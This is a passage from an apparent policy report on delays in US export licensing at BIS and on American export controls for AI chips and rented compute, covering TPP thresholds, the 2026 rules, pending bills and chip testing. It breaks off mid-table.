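One explanation for the delays is a shortage of staff. Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles licences, had 217 funded posts in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in fiscal year 2024, while applications had risen by 53 per cent by 2023. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had stopped mentioning its last one, from 2016, in budget requests after 2017. But BIS averaged 38 days in 2023, so flat staffing doesn't by itself explain the longer waits.

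Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's 218 employees had left by spring 2026, according to Transport Topics, and some of its sources counted at least 15 licensing officers among them. BIS processed about 174 applications per post in 2023. If it had a fifth fewer people in 2025, it processed about 175 each that year. Output seems to have fallen in line with staffing, as it would if there weren't enough people to do the work. The comparison is crude because some of these employees write rules instead of reviewing licences, and some may have left only in 2026. The departures also can't explain the jump from 38 days to 60, which came before them.

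The applications may also have become harder to process. BIS told GAO that its workload had grown because of new controls on Russia, closer scrutiny of China and the transfer of some firearms licensing from the State Department. All of these had begun by 2023, when the average was still 38 days. They could explain the jump only if they took up much more time in 2024, or if more cases led to disputes between departments, which BIS says lengthen processing. BIS's latest annual report doesn't include the number of disputed applications.

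Difficult cases probably contribute to the long waits for China. But firms in the CSIS survey that didn't name China as a primary market had a median wait of 135 days, more than twice the official average. The survey couldn't separate licences for allies from those for countries of concern, so some of these firms may have had difficult cases too.

The third explanation is policy holds, in which leaders stop a whole class of applications until they decide on a policy. Bloomberg's source said licensing officers were told early in 2025 to suspend all processing. Bloomberg also examined photographs of a licensing officer's procedures, which showed the pause in effect that March. Several firms later told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final approval stage while staff waited for guidance from BIS's leaders.

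Much of the criticism concerns Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS. One current and two former employees told NPR that he personally screened every application because he was afraid of making a wrong decision. Bloomberg's sources instead described a power to review and veto nearly every licence, with a computer system to help him use it. BIS processed about 120 applications per working day in 2025, so spending five minutes on each would take him ten hours a day. If he reads them all, a queue is almost inevitable, but if he picks out only a few, the rest can proceed without waiting for him.

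The person familiar with BIS's work denied that closer control had caused a backlog and blamed the lower output on the shutdown and the fall in applications. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause and that the statistics showed no change. The average processing time rose from 60 days to 62, which seems to support him, but that average covers only processed applications and so leaves out the ones a hold would stop.

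Kate Koren, who worked at BIS until January 2026, told NPR that the agency's leaders were unsure of the direction of policy. The administration had gone back and forth between restricting technology and promoting sales, especially after President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in October 2025. Koren also co-wrote the CSIS survey, so her account and the survey aren't fully independent evidence.

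Recording where applications get stuck would give better evidence. If they wait for months before an officer picks them up, BIS probably needs more officers. If they wait while other departments review them, the cause may be difficult cases or poor information sharing. If officers have signed them but nobody has released them, that suggests the leadership is causing the delay. Firms told CSIS about both waits for an officer and signed applications that were not released, so hiring more officers would probably solve only part of the problem. On the present evidence, policy holds best explain the longest waits for China, and staff losses help explain the lower output. The jump in 2024 is still largely unexplained.

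### Waiting without reasons

Secrecy makes a delay more expensive because the applicant doesn't know how to respond. Suppose a firm has waited 200 days for a license to ship a machine. If BIS needs a clearer statement from the customer, the firm could send one that afternoon. If the Defense Department is still reviewing the application, the firm might ask the customer to wait another month. If BIS has stopped approving that kind of machine for China, the firm should probably offer the customer something else. Without an explanation, the firm can't tell which of these to do.

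An applicant can't easily contest a delay, because there is no decision to appeal while the application is on hold. When BIS intends to refuse an application, it gives the applicant reasons, and the applicant can respond and appeal. In the CSIS survey, 71 per cent of firms named lack of transparency as a main problem, and only 8 per cent called BIS "very responsive".

Title 50 of the *United States Code* already requires the Commerce Department to be transparent with applicants about the status of their applications, and it bans fees in connection with those applications. Yet several firms told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to learn the status of an application. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that when companies complained of delays, Kessler told them to simply call him to have a licence approved.

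This favours firms that can afford the right lawyer or reach the Under Secretary by phone, though none of it is evidence of bribery. CSIS could say little about how smaller exporters manage, because 94 per cent of the firms it surveyed had more than 500 employees.

Ordinary contact between companies and officials has become harder. Kessler allegedly urged staff in 2025 to limit direct communication with companies and to enter all meetings in a central spreadsheet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*, citing a Reuters report. Recording meetings is a sensible precaution against private lobbying, but discouraging routine contact makes private connections more valuable.

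According to Zheng, BIS has also reportedly cut most meetings of the technical committees through which companies advise it on its rules. In November 2026, *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) still described a department putting more emphasis on enforcement and engaging less with industry.

Some of the rules are hard to see. BIS can notify a company through an "is informed" letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter works quickly, but other firms may not know about it or may be unsure whether the same reasoning applies to them. In the Business Council's survey, 38 per cent of companies complained about the growing use of such non-standard tools.

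### What officials can publish

Officials have good reasons to keep some things secret. If BIS tells an exporter that an informant linked its customer to a missile programme, the customer may work out who the informant is. Applications can contain designs, prices and customers' names that a rival would want. If BIS explained which signs make it suspicious, front companies would avoid them.

These reasons justify hiding some of the evidence in a case, but they don't justify hiding how long the case has taken.

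| Information | Who could have it | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The stage an application has reached | The applicant | Use broad stages that don't identify an intelligence inquiry |
| Missing documents or technical details | The applicant | Leave out questions that would reveal a source |
| A hold on a whole class of exports | Applicants in that class, or the public | Describe the class without naming customers |
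| Number of pending applications and their ages | The public | Use totals |
| Median times by country and type of item | The public | Combine small groups |
| Evidence linking a buyer to a weapons programme | Officials with clearance | Give the applicant a summary where possible |

If only one American company sells a type of laser to Malaysia, publishing the processing time for that laser and country could reveal a deal to the company's competitors. BIS could reduce this risk by combining any group of fewer than, say, ten applications with a larger one. It could also publish a median next to each average, because a few very old cases can raise an average a lot.

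Even a broad status notice reveals some information. A buyer who sees that its application has been with other departments for six months may guess that somebody is investigating it. But six months of silence would suggest much the same thing, so the notice probably adds little risk.

A policy hold is more sensitive if the government wants to use the licences in a negotiation, because announcing the hold could harden the other side's position. That could justify keeping quiet for a few weeks during the talks, but it's a poor reason to leave an exporter without an explanation for a year.

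The UK government publishes targets for its licensing times and acknowledged missing them in 2025, although performance improved later in the year. It also said that moving to a new digital system had caused short-term difficulties. So a government can report its own delays without publishing individual cases, and new software may slow licensing before speeding it up.

### The security case for taking longer

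A licence is hard to undo once the goods have left, whereas an exporter can usually ship later if officials take too long, which is a reasonable argument for accepting some delay on dangerous items. The White House said in Bloomberg's report that the days of "rubberstamping" were over. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) points out that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties it considers a security risk. Most were for the Chinese technology companies SMIC and Huawei. BIS granted only 16 new licences for listed companies in the last nine months of 2025.

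This is good evidence that the policy became stricter, but not that the earlier licences caused harm, since some may have covered unimportant goods. The two figures also cover periods of very different lengths. BIS doesn't say how many of the other applications it refused and how many it left undecided. Both outcomes stop the export, but a refusal gives the exporter an answer.

Longer reviews improve security most when officials use the time to learn something. In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks, but only 54 took place before a licence decision, roughly one for every 565 applications it processed in the calendar year. Inspections of customers' factories therefore can't account for most of the longer waits. Reviewers may have learned more from intelligence reports, and a visit isn't useful in every case.

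A strict licensing policy can still make its standards public. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants stricter review of sensitive technology, and his bill would enforce a presumption of denial, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). Under that presumption, officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve it. The bill would also make BIS publish the standards that officers should consider when applying the presumption, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8284*.

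The committee approved McCaul's bill by 43 votes to 1. Senators from both parties have introduced a version, citing technology reaching China and growing licence delays, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026).

### Deadlines, notices and statistics

The main bill aimed at the delays is the U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026), which Democrat Gregory Meeks and Republican Darrell Issa introduced on 15 April 2026. A week later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee sent it to the full House by 44 votes to none, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). The bill hadn't become law by August, when PolicySoup's *H.R. 8289 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it at the committee stage. That tracker didn't record the April vote, so it's weak evidence of where the bill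 stood.

Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee cited the CSIS survey in support of the bill, but said that 78 per cent of firms had reported significant increases in processing times. In the published survey, 78 per cent reported some increase and 67 per cent reported a significant one.

The bill says that the Commerce Secretary "should" decide an application within 90 days. That wording is weaker than the existing executive order's, which the bill quotes and which says that applications "shall" be resolved or referred to the President within 90 days. The bill does start counting when the firm submits the application, not when BIS registers it, and it doesn't list the delays that the present rules exclude from the 90 days. But BIS would face no penalty for missing the deadline.

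A binding deadline would need a consequence for missing it. A court could order BIS to decide, or the application could pass automatically to a named official who had to approve or refuse it within ten days. Officials could still meet the deadline by refusing cases they hadn't finished reviewing or by returning applications to restart the clock. Any deadline should come with figures on refusals and returns, which the bill does require.

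Approval by default is the strongest remedy for a reviewer who doesn't act, and the UN used it for Iraq and Iran. It's much riskier where one mistaken approval could send thousands of advanced chips to a military user. Under such a rule, some applications could have been approved during the 43-day shutdown simply because their reviewers weren't at work. The bill doesn't propose approval by default. The rule could suit replacement parts for a customer in an allied country with a clean record, where the chance of diversion is low and the harm limited. For sensitive goods, sending late cases to a more senior official is safer.

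The bill's status notice is more useful. If BIS hadn't decided after 120 days, it would have to tell the applicant the status, explain the delay and ask for any information it still needed. A firm could then supply a missing document. But 120 days is nearly twice the official average, and BIS might satisfy the rule by saying only that the application was under review. CSIS suggested automatic updates at set stages and clearer explanations of policy holds, which would help applicants earlier.

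BIS would also have to send two congressional committees quarterly figures with medians as well as averages, broken down by country and type of item. The figures would fill the largest gap in the official average by including the number of applications pending for at least 90 days, with a summary of the reasons. They would also show how many applications were on hold, were with other departments, or had been signed by an officer but not yet released. This would help distinguish delays caused by a staff shortage from those caused by a leadership decision. The bill doesn't require BIS to publish the reports, but it does require GAO to audit the licensing process and post the results.

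Reporting requirements may also slow licensing. In August 2025 Congress required annual reports on end-use checks and on certain licence applications involving listed companies, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). A lawyer told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that he expected BIS to take longer over the applications it had to report because Congress would scrutinise them. He thought the attention might also bring BIS more money and shorten reviews in the long run. Counts from an existing database should create less work than a report on individual cases.

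Licensing still needs staff to review applications. BIS's budget rose by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement. Its 2027 request included 370 more enforcement posts, plus engineers and technical experts for licensing, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. CSIS also recommended letting career staff decide more routine cases. The bill says that licensing officers with relevant expertise "shall play an essential role" in every review, but it doesn't prevent an Under Secretary from reviewing their decisions.

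The queue may soon grow. From 19 November 2026, a new rule requires licences for more exports of advanced chips, including many to Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). By Little's law, every ten extra applications a day would add 620 to the queue if each took 62 days, and 2,000 if each took 200.

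## What the United States licenses in AI compute

American export controls on AI compute cover advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. BIS considers where the chips are going and where the buyer has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid the controls by buying through a subsidiary in Malaysia. Since 19 November 2026, whether a licence is needed can also depend on who rents the chips' computing power after delivery.

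The strictest rules apply to Macau and Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 covered countries. A company falls under these rules if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

These were the main requirements in early December 2026:

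| Transaction | Licence required? | How BIS reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Export from the United States to a user in China or Macau of a chip below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth | Yes | Case by case, if the exporter supplies the required certificates |
| Export of a faster AI chip to China or Macau | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Export of an AI chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
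| Export of an AI chip to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient has an American headquarters or parent and the supplier reports monthly | Case by case |
| Export of an AI chip to a data centre anywhere that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million aggregate TPP | Yes, unless they use it only for commercial recommendations | Case by case |

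### Calculating TPP

Total processing performance (TPP) combines a chip's speed with the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can theoretically do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what an AI chip does. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately.

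The version of Nvidia's H100 for large servers can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, each of which counts as two operations, so the chip's TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. The chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number is half as long, so the result is almost the same. When the results differ, BIS uses the highest. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations that skip some of the zeros, but BIS's formula uses the ordinary speed.

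Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips, so a thousand H100s have about 15.8 million. It measures speed, not the amount of computing done, so a customer who rents those chips for a day has access to the same aggregate TPP as one who rents them for a year, although the second can do 365 times as much work.

### Thresholds and the chips designed to fit them

The controls of October 2022 covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 GB/s, so the controls did not cover it.

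A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the thresholds, replacing connection speed with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless of its connection speed, and some chips with a lower TPP needed one if they were dense enough. Counting density makes it harder to get around the limit by dividing one large chip into several small ones. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) also described a "grey zone" of chips below the new threshold. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling these chips, and BIS could restrict them later.

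Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9. These were just below two of the new limits, a TPP of 2,400 and a density of 3.2. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too.

| Chip | TPP | How it stood under the controls |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Controlled from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Below the 2022 connection limit, controlled from late 2023 |
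| H20 | 2,368 | Below the 2023 limits, needed a licence from April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Controlled, with case-by-case review for China since January 2026 |

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory is fast. Fast memory helps when running a trained model, because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from memory as it produces an answer. A limit based on TPP alone therefore does not fully reflect how useful such a chip is.

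A buyer can also make up for some of the lost speed by using more chips, although that takes more power and the chips spend more time exchanging data. A threshold therefore makes computing more expensive but does not cap the amount a buyer can do.

### The January 2026 rule on China and Macau

On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial for some chips with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is closer to both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

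The change applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped from a third country and for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. So an H200 shipped from the United States to a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, but one shipped to the company's data centre in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. After BIS stopped enforcing a later rule, some exporters doubted that the licence requirement still covered such subsidiaries. BIS confirmed on 31 May that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

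To get case-by-case review, an exporter must show that, for a given product, it will send China and Macau at most half as much computing power as it has shipped to American customers. The count of American shipments runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. If American customers have received 200,000 units of a chip, up to 100,000 can go to China and Macau. Once American customers switch to a newer chip, the allowance for the old one stops growing.

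The cap also discourages redesigns like the A800 and the H20. It is set at half of a chip's American sales, so it would be zero for a chip made only for China. BIS said the policy applied to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

The exporter must also certify that the sale won't delay existing or new orders from American customers for any of its advanced chips, not only the model going to China. It must also certify that production for China won't take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

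An exporter can easily sign the supply certificate when factories have spare capacity. When they are full, almost any production run for China could have made something for an American buyer instead, so an honest exporter might struggle to sign. BIS says it will routinely check the certificates, but to prove one false it would need to know a good deal about what the factory could have made instead.

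The remaining conditions concern what happens at the Chinese data centre:

- The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no prohibited party will get remote access to them.
- The data centre's operator describes its know-your-customer checks and its physical security, and the exporter passes this to BIS.
- The exporter lists the intended remote users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose company or ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
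- If the operator rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may transfer model weights trained on them to users whom the licence application didn't disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory confirms the chips' specifications before they leave.

The condition on weights could cause problems for Chinese AI companies that publish their models. Anyone can download published weights, so a company that trained a model on rented H200s and then released it would seem to be transferring the weights to undisclosed users. The condition may therefore deter some of the developers who would otherwise most want the chips.

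### What was licensed and shipped

The exporter must tell BIS how many chips it has shipped to American customers, but the rule doesn't require BIS to publish how many it licenses for China. Since individual applications are confidential, the rule gives outsiders no running total of approvals or deliveries. Approvals would also be a poor measure of sales, because a customer can cancel an order after BIS licenses it.

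BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year. That is few compared with the roughly 30,500 it processed in 2025, but one application can cover thousands of chips.

Several obstacles could keep sales low even if BIS approved every complete application. The supply certificate is hardest to provide when demand for chips is highest. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) reports a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. The rule covers only exports from the United States, and manufacturers in Taiwan make most of these chips, so the chips have to enter the United States before they can go to China.

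Chinese companies may not want to buy the chips on these terms, or their government may not want them to. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged domestic companies from buying the H20. A Chinese buyer of the H200 would also have to give the American government details of its customers and its security. This evidence does not show which obstacle has mattered most. Publishing the number of chips requested, approved and delivered would help to distinguish refusals by BIS from orders that Chinese customers never placed.

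### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company that can't buy enough chips can rent them in another country. The controls had long restricted physical sales to Chinese companies, but it was less clear whether they covered renting. BIS addressed this with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under criminal investigation.

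The official texts now call AI "super intelligence", a term that NPR traces to an executive order in September, but the rule isn't limited to systems that are more intelligent than people. It concerns advanced chips, and one of its stated aims is to stop companies from countries of concern from using them to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

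A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The control applies to data centres in any country, including close allies. It also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight gives the example of a data centre that rents chips to an unrestricted customer, which then uses them to train models for a Chinese company.

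The obligation continues after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator needs authorisation if it changes from a permitted use to one above the threshold, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Data centres that American companies operate abroad are not exempt, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the control either.

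Suppliers must get enough information about a data centre's customer checks to know whether Chinese or other restricted owners directly or indirectly control any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide this, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight and WilmerHale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) instead describes the missing information as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. A supplier might resolve a red flag with evidence from another source, while a presumption of knowledge would be harder to overcome.

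A data centre operator that stays silent therefore has a harder time buying chips. But a dishonest one can still supply a false customer list, and a supplier in another country may have no good way to check it.

The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Such systems only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. An online shop could use the exception for a system that ranks shoes by a customer's likely interest, but not for a chatbot that writes advice about them, even though both could run on identical hardware.

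The same rule tightens controls on chip manufacture. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, so a restricted company could get an advanced AI chip made by describing it as something else. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were controlled data-centre chips, and the rule narrows the ways a foundry can show otherwise. A foundry also needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips to any destination if BIS has neither approved nor authorised the designer. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as "authorised", so those without existing approval face immediate disruption.

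### One customer at two linked sites

Suppose a cloud company has two data centres in Japan and rents 500 H100s at each to the same company from Beijing.

| Chips rented to the customer | Calculation | Aggregate TPP | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at one site | 500 × 15,824 | 7,912,000 | No |
| 1,000 at two linked sites | 1,000 × 15,824 | 15,824,000 | Yes |

Neither site passes the threshold alone, but the two together do if they are linked, which means they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough. If they are linked, a supplier that knows about the arrangement needs a licence to send the cloud company more advanced chips for either site. If the cloud company was providing this service before the rule came out, it needs a licence to continue.

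About 760 H100s reach the threshold, close to the TechCrunch estimate of 750 reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). According to WilmerHale, the count combines the access that all restricted companies receive, so the total would be the same if the 500 chips at the second site went to a company from Shanghai instead.

The cloud company could try to get below the threshold by running the sites independently. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider whether to separate the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. The Beijing company might also rent 500 chips from each of two unrelated cloud companies. It would still have a thousand chips, but neither supplier would pass the threshold if their sites weren't linked. Splitting the chips into two disconnected groups makes training one large model less convenient, but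 matters much less for running many copies of a finished model.

The threshold is low compared with the largest training projects. 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, the amount of training at which an earlier American rule would have controlled a model's weights. They could still train smaller models, or run a finished one for many users. WilmerHale also calls the threshold notably low, and expects more companies to exceed it than would have exceeded the earlier rule's limit for small orders.

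A customer's share of a data centre's computing power can matter too. BIS says an older rule already required a licence if a restricted company remotely used more than half of it. If each Japanese site had 800 H100s, the Beijing company would be using 62.5 per cent. On BIS's reading, a supplier that had shipped those chips for the company's use without a licence would have broken the older rule, and BIS says such suppliers should report themselves. If each site had 2,000 chips, the share would be 25 per cent and only the new threshold would matter. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable.

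### Six countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS cited a higher risk of diversion. When it reviews licence applications, it will consider the effect on national security, how well the country's own export controls work, and how much the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

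Recipients with an American headquarters or an American ultimate parent don't need a licence if their supplier reports each month. The report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for approval, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence to get the same chips. The exemption gives the American company a commercial advantage, and the report gives BIS a record of the shipment. The separate data-centre control still applies if the American company rents enough of the chips to Chinese customers.

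BIS extended some of its chip controls to the United Arab Emirates in 2023, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), so the UAE requirement that Holland & Knight describes as new was only partly new. It has an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities, which is probably the important change because it makes access depend on who takes part.

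BIS can add countries to the list, and The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. Without such measures, a buyer refused a licence in Malaysia could move its project to a country with no licence requirement, although the worldwide control on data centres would still apply there.

### Approving a site or rationing a country

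The November rule formally ended two earlier designs. In the autumn of 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let BIS approve a data centre once, after which American exporters could ship to it without a licence for each order. BIS would first review the operator, and could ask for details of its customers, security and compliance procedures. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country also had to give assurances that the technology would be safe.

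A single approval suits a data centre that buys the same equipment repeatedly, because officials don't have to review the operator again for every shipment. But the operator's customers can change after the approval, so BIS would also need regular reports and the power to withdraw the approval.

In January 2025 the Biden administration split the programme in two as part of a much larger scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies from the United States and certain allies could apply for a universal authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. Other companies could apply for a national authorisation, which covered specified places up to a specified scale. One condition of universal authorisation was 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

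The Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips everywhere in the world and then made exceptions by country:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, the UK and Taiwan, could receive chips under an exception with few limits.
- Dozens of countries in a middle tier, including India, Israel, Poland and the UAE, had national caps on total computing power.
- China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial.

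Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compared the quota system to wartime rationing. A company from a middle-tier country could get more than six times its country's ordinary allowance if it received national authorisation. Otherwise, it had to compete with other importers for what was left of the quota.

A separate exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is more than twice the November rule's threshold, but the older limit counted chips delivered to a buyer in a year, while the November threshold counts the computing power that restricted companies can use at one time.

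A national cap limits a country's total whoever the buyers are, so regulators don't need to predict which buyers will divert chips. But even harmless buyers can't get chips once the quota runs out. Industry and allied governments objected to the effects, and in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The older licence requirements remained. BIS also warned that providing chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

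The November rule removed the country tiers, the control on model weights and the approvals for data centres. The general programme for approving foreign end users still covers other goods. BIS has stopped rationing exports to most of the world and now concentrates on restricted companies and on countries where it thinks diversion is likely.

### Whether the law reaches rented compute

Export law normally concerns goods that move or technology that someone discloses. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Tokyo, the chip stays in Tokyo, and the company sends in data and instructions and gets results back.

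BIS used to advise that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", the American export regulations, because the provider doesn't ship or transmit a controlled item to the user. WilmerHale quotes this advice, and TIMEWELL's *Remote access export control gap* dates it to 2009 and adds that a provider didn't have to ask about its customer's nationality.

BIS now relies on a different part of the regulations, which treats a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a transfer that can need a licence. On this argument, an operator that switches its chips from Japanese customers to a Chinese AI company makes such a transfer even if the servers stay in place. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. It could also say that the 2009 advice was about whether computing is an export to the customer, not whether the chips have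 a new use.

The argument is most convincing for new shipments. BIS already requires a licence when a supplier knows its goods are going to a weapons programme, and here too the supplier would know about a prohibited use before shipping. The argument is weaker for a data centre that lawfully imported its chips years ago and still serves the same Chinese customer. The operator has received no new shipment and the use hasn't changed, yet the rule requires it to get a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition that licence would lift.

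BIS's critics can also point to its past support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access as a separate category alongside exports. WilmerHale infers from this support that BIS thought it needed a change in the law, though an agency might also want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. However, the bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Michael Lawler, told Congress that physical export controls don't apply to remote access, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

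The administration seems to have been divided. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that departments disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

Nvidia had warned buyers that the bill would increase the risk of prosecution for both sides of a sale. It also said it would stop selling to anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. The November threshold can be much stricter. A data centre with 20,000 H100s that rents a tenth of them to Chinese companies is well within Nvidia's limit, but those 2,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of about 31.6 million.

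Law firms have advised chip and data-centre companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. These firms work for the companies the rule affects, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses in it. Their point about the missing prohibition is still serious, because an operator can't easily judge its legal risk without knowing which rule it would be breaking.

Many members of Congress want stronger controls. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026, but TIMEWELL reported in August that it had stalled in the Senate. According to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*, members of both parties promoted bills after the Nvidia scandal that would let Congress review chip exports and possibly block sales the administration had approved.

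The November rule was still in force when Holland & Knight and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney described it on 1 and 3 December, and neither mentioned an amendment. Its remaining deadlines are close together:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2026 | The 30-day allowance ends for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days end for data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold |

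BIS can revise the rule after reading the comments. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again.

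## How outsiders can check chips and data centres

An exporter of AI chips has to tell BIS how fast the chips are, where they will go and who will use them. A laboratory can check the speed precisely, while inspections and signal timing can show roughly where a chip is. It's much harder to check what customers do with the chips, and most methods for that are either paperwork reviews or proposals that nobody has put into practice yet.

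### Testing the chip

Under the January 2026 rule on sales to China and Macau, a laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States. It confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, built-in memory and speed of connection to other chips are no higher than the exporter declared. The exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to BIS before shipping.

BIS requires the laboratory to have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company from Macau or an arms-embargoed country may control it. The laboratory is a third-party verifier because it can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale, and a testing fee is the only benefit it may get from the export.

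The exporter still chooses the laboratory, so a laboratory that wants repeat business has some reason to be lenient. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they name a new one.

The laboratory can test a representative sample that it picks from each batch, and the rule sets no sample size. Suppose a share *p* of the chips in a large batch is faster than declared. If the laboratory tests *n* chips at random, the chance that it misses all the faster ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

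| Chips tested | Chance of missing them if 10% are too fast | If 1% are too fast | If 0.1% are too fast |
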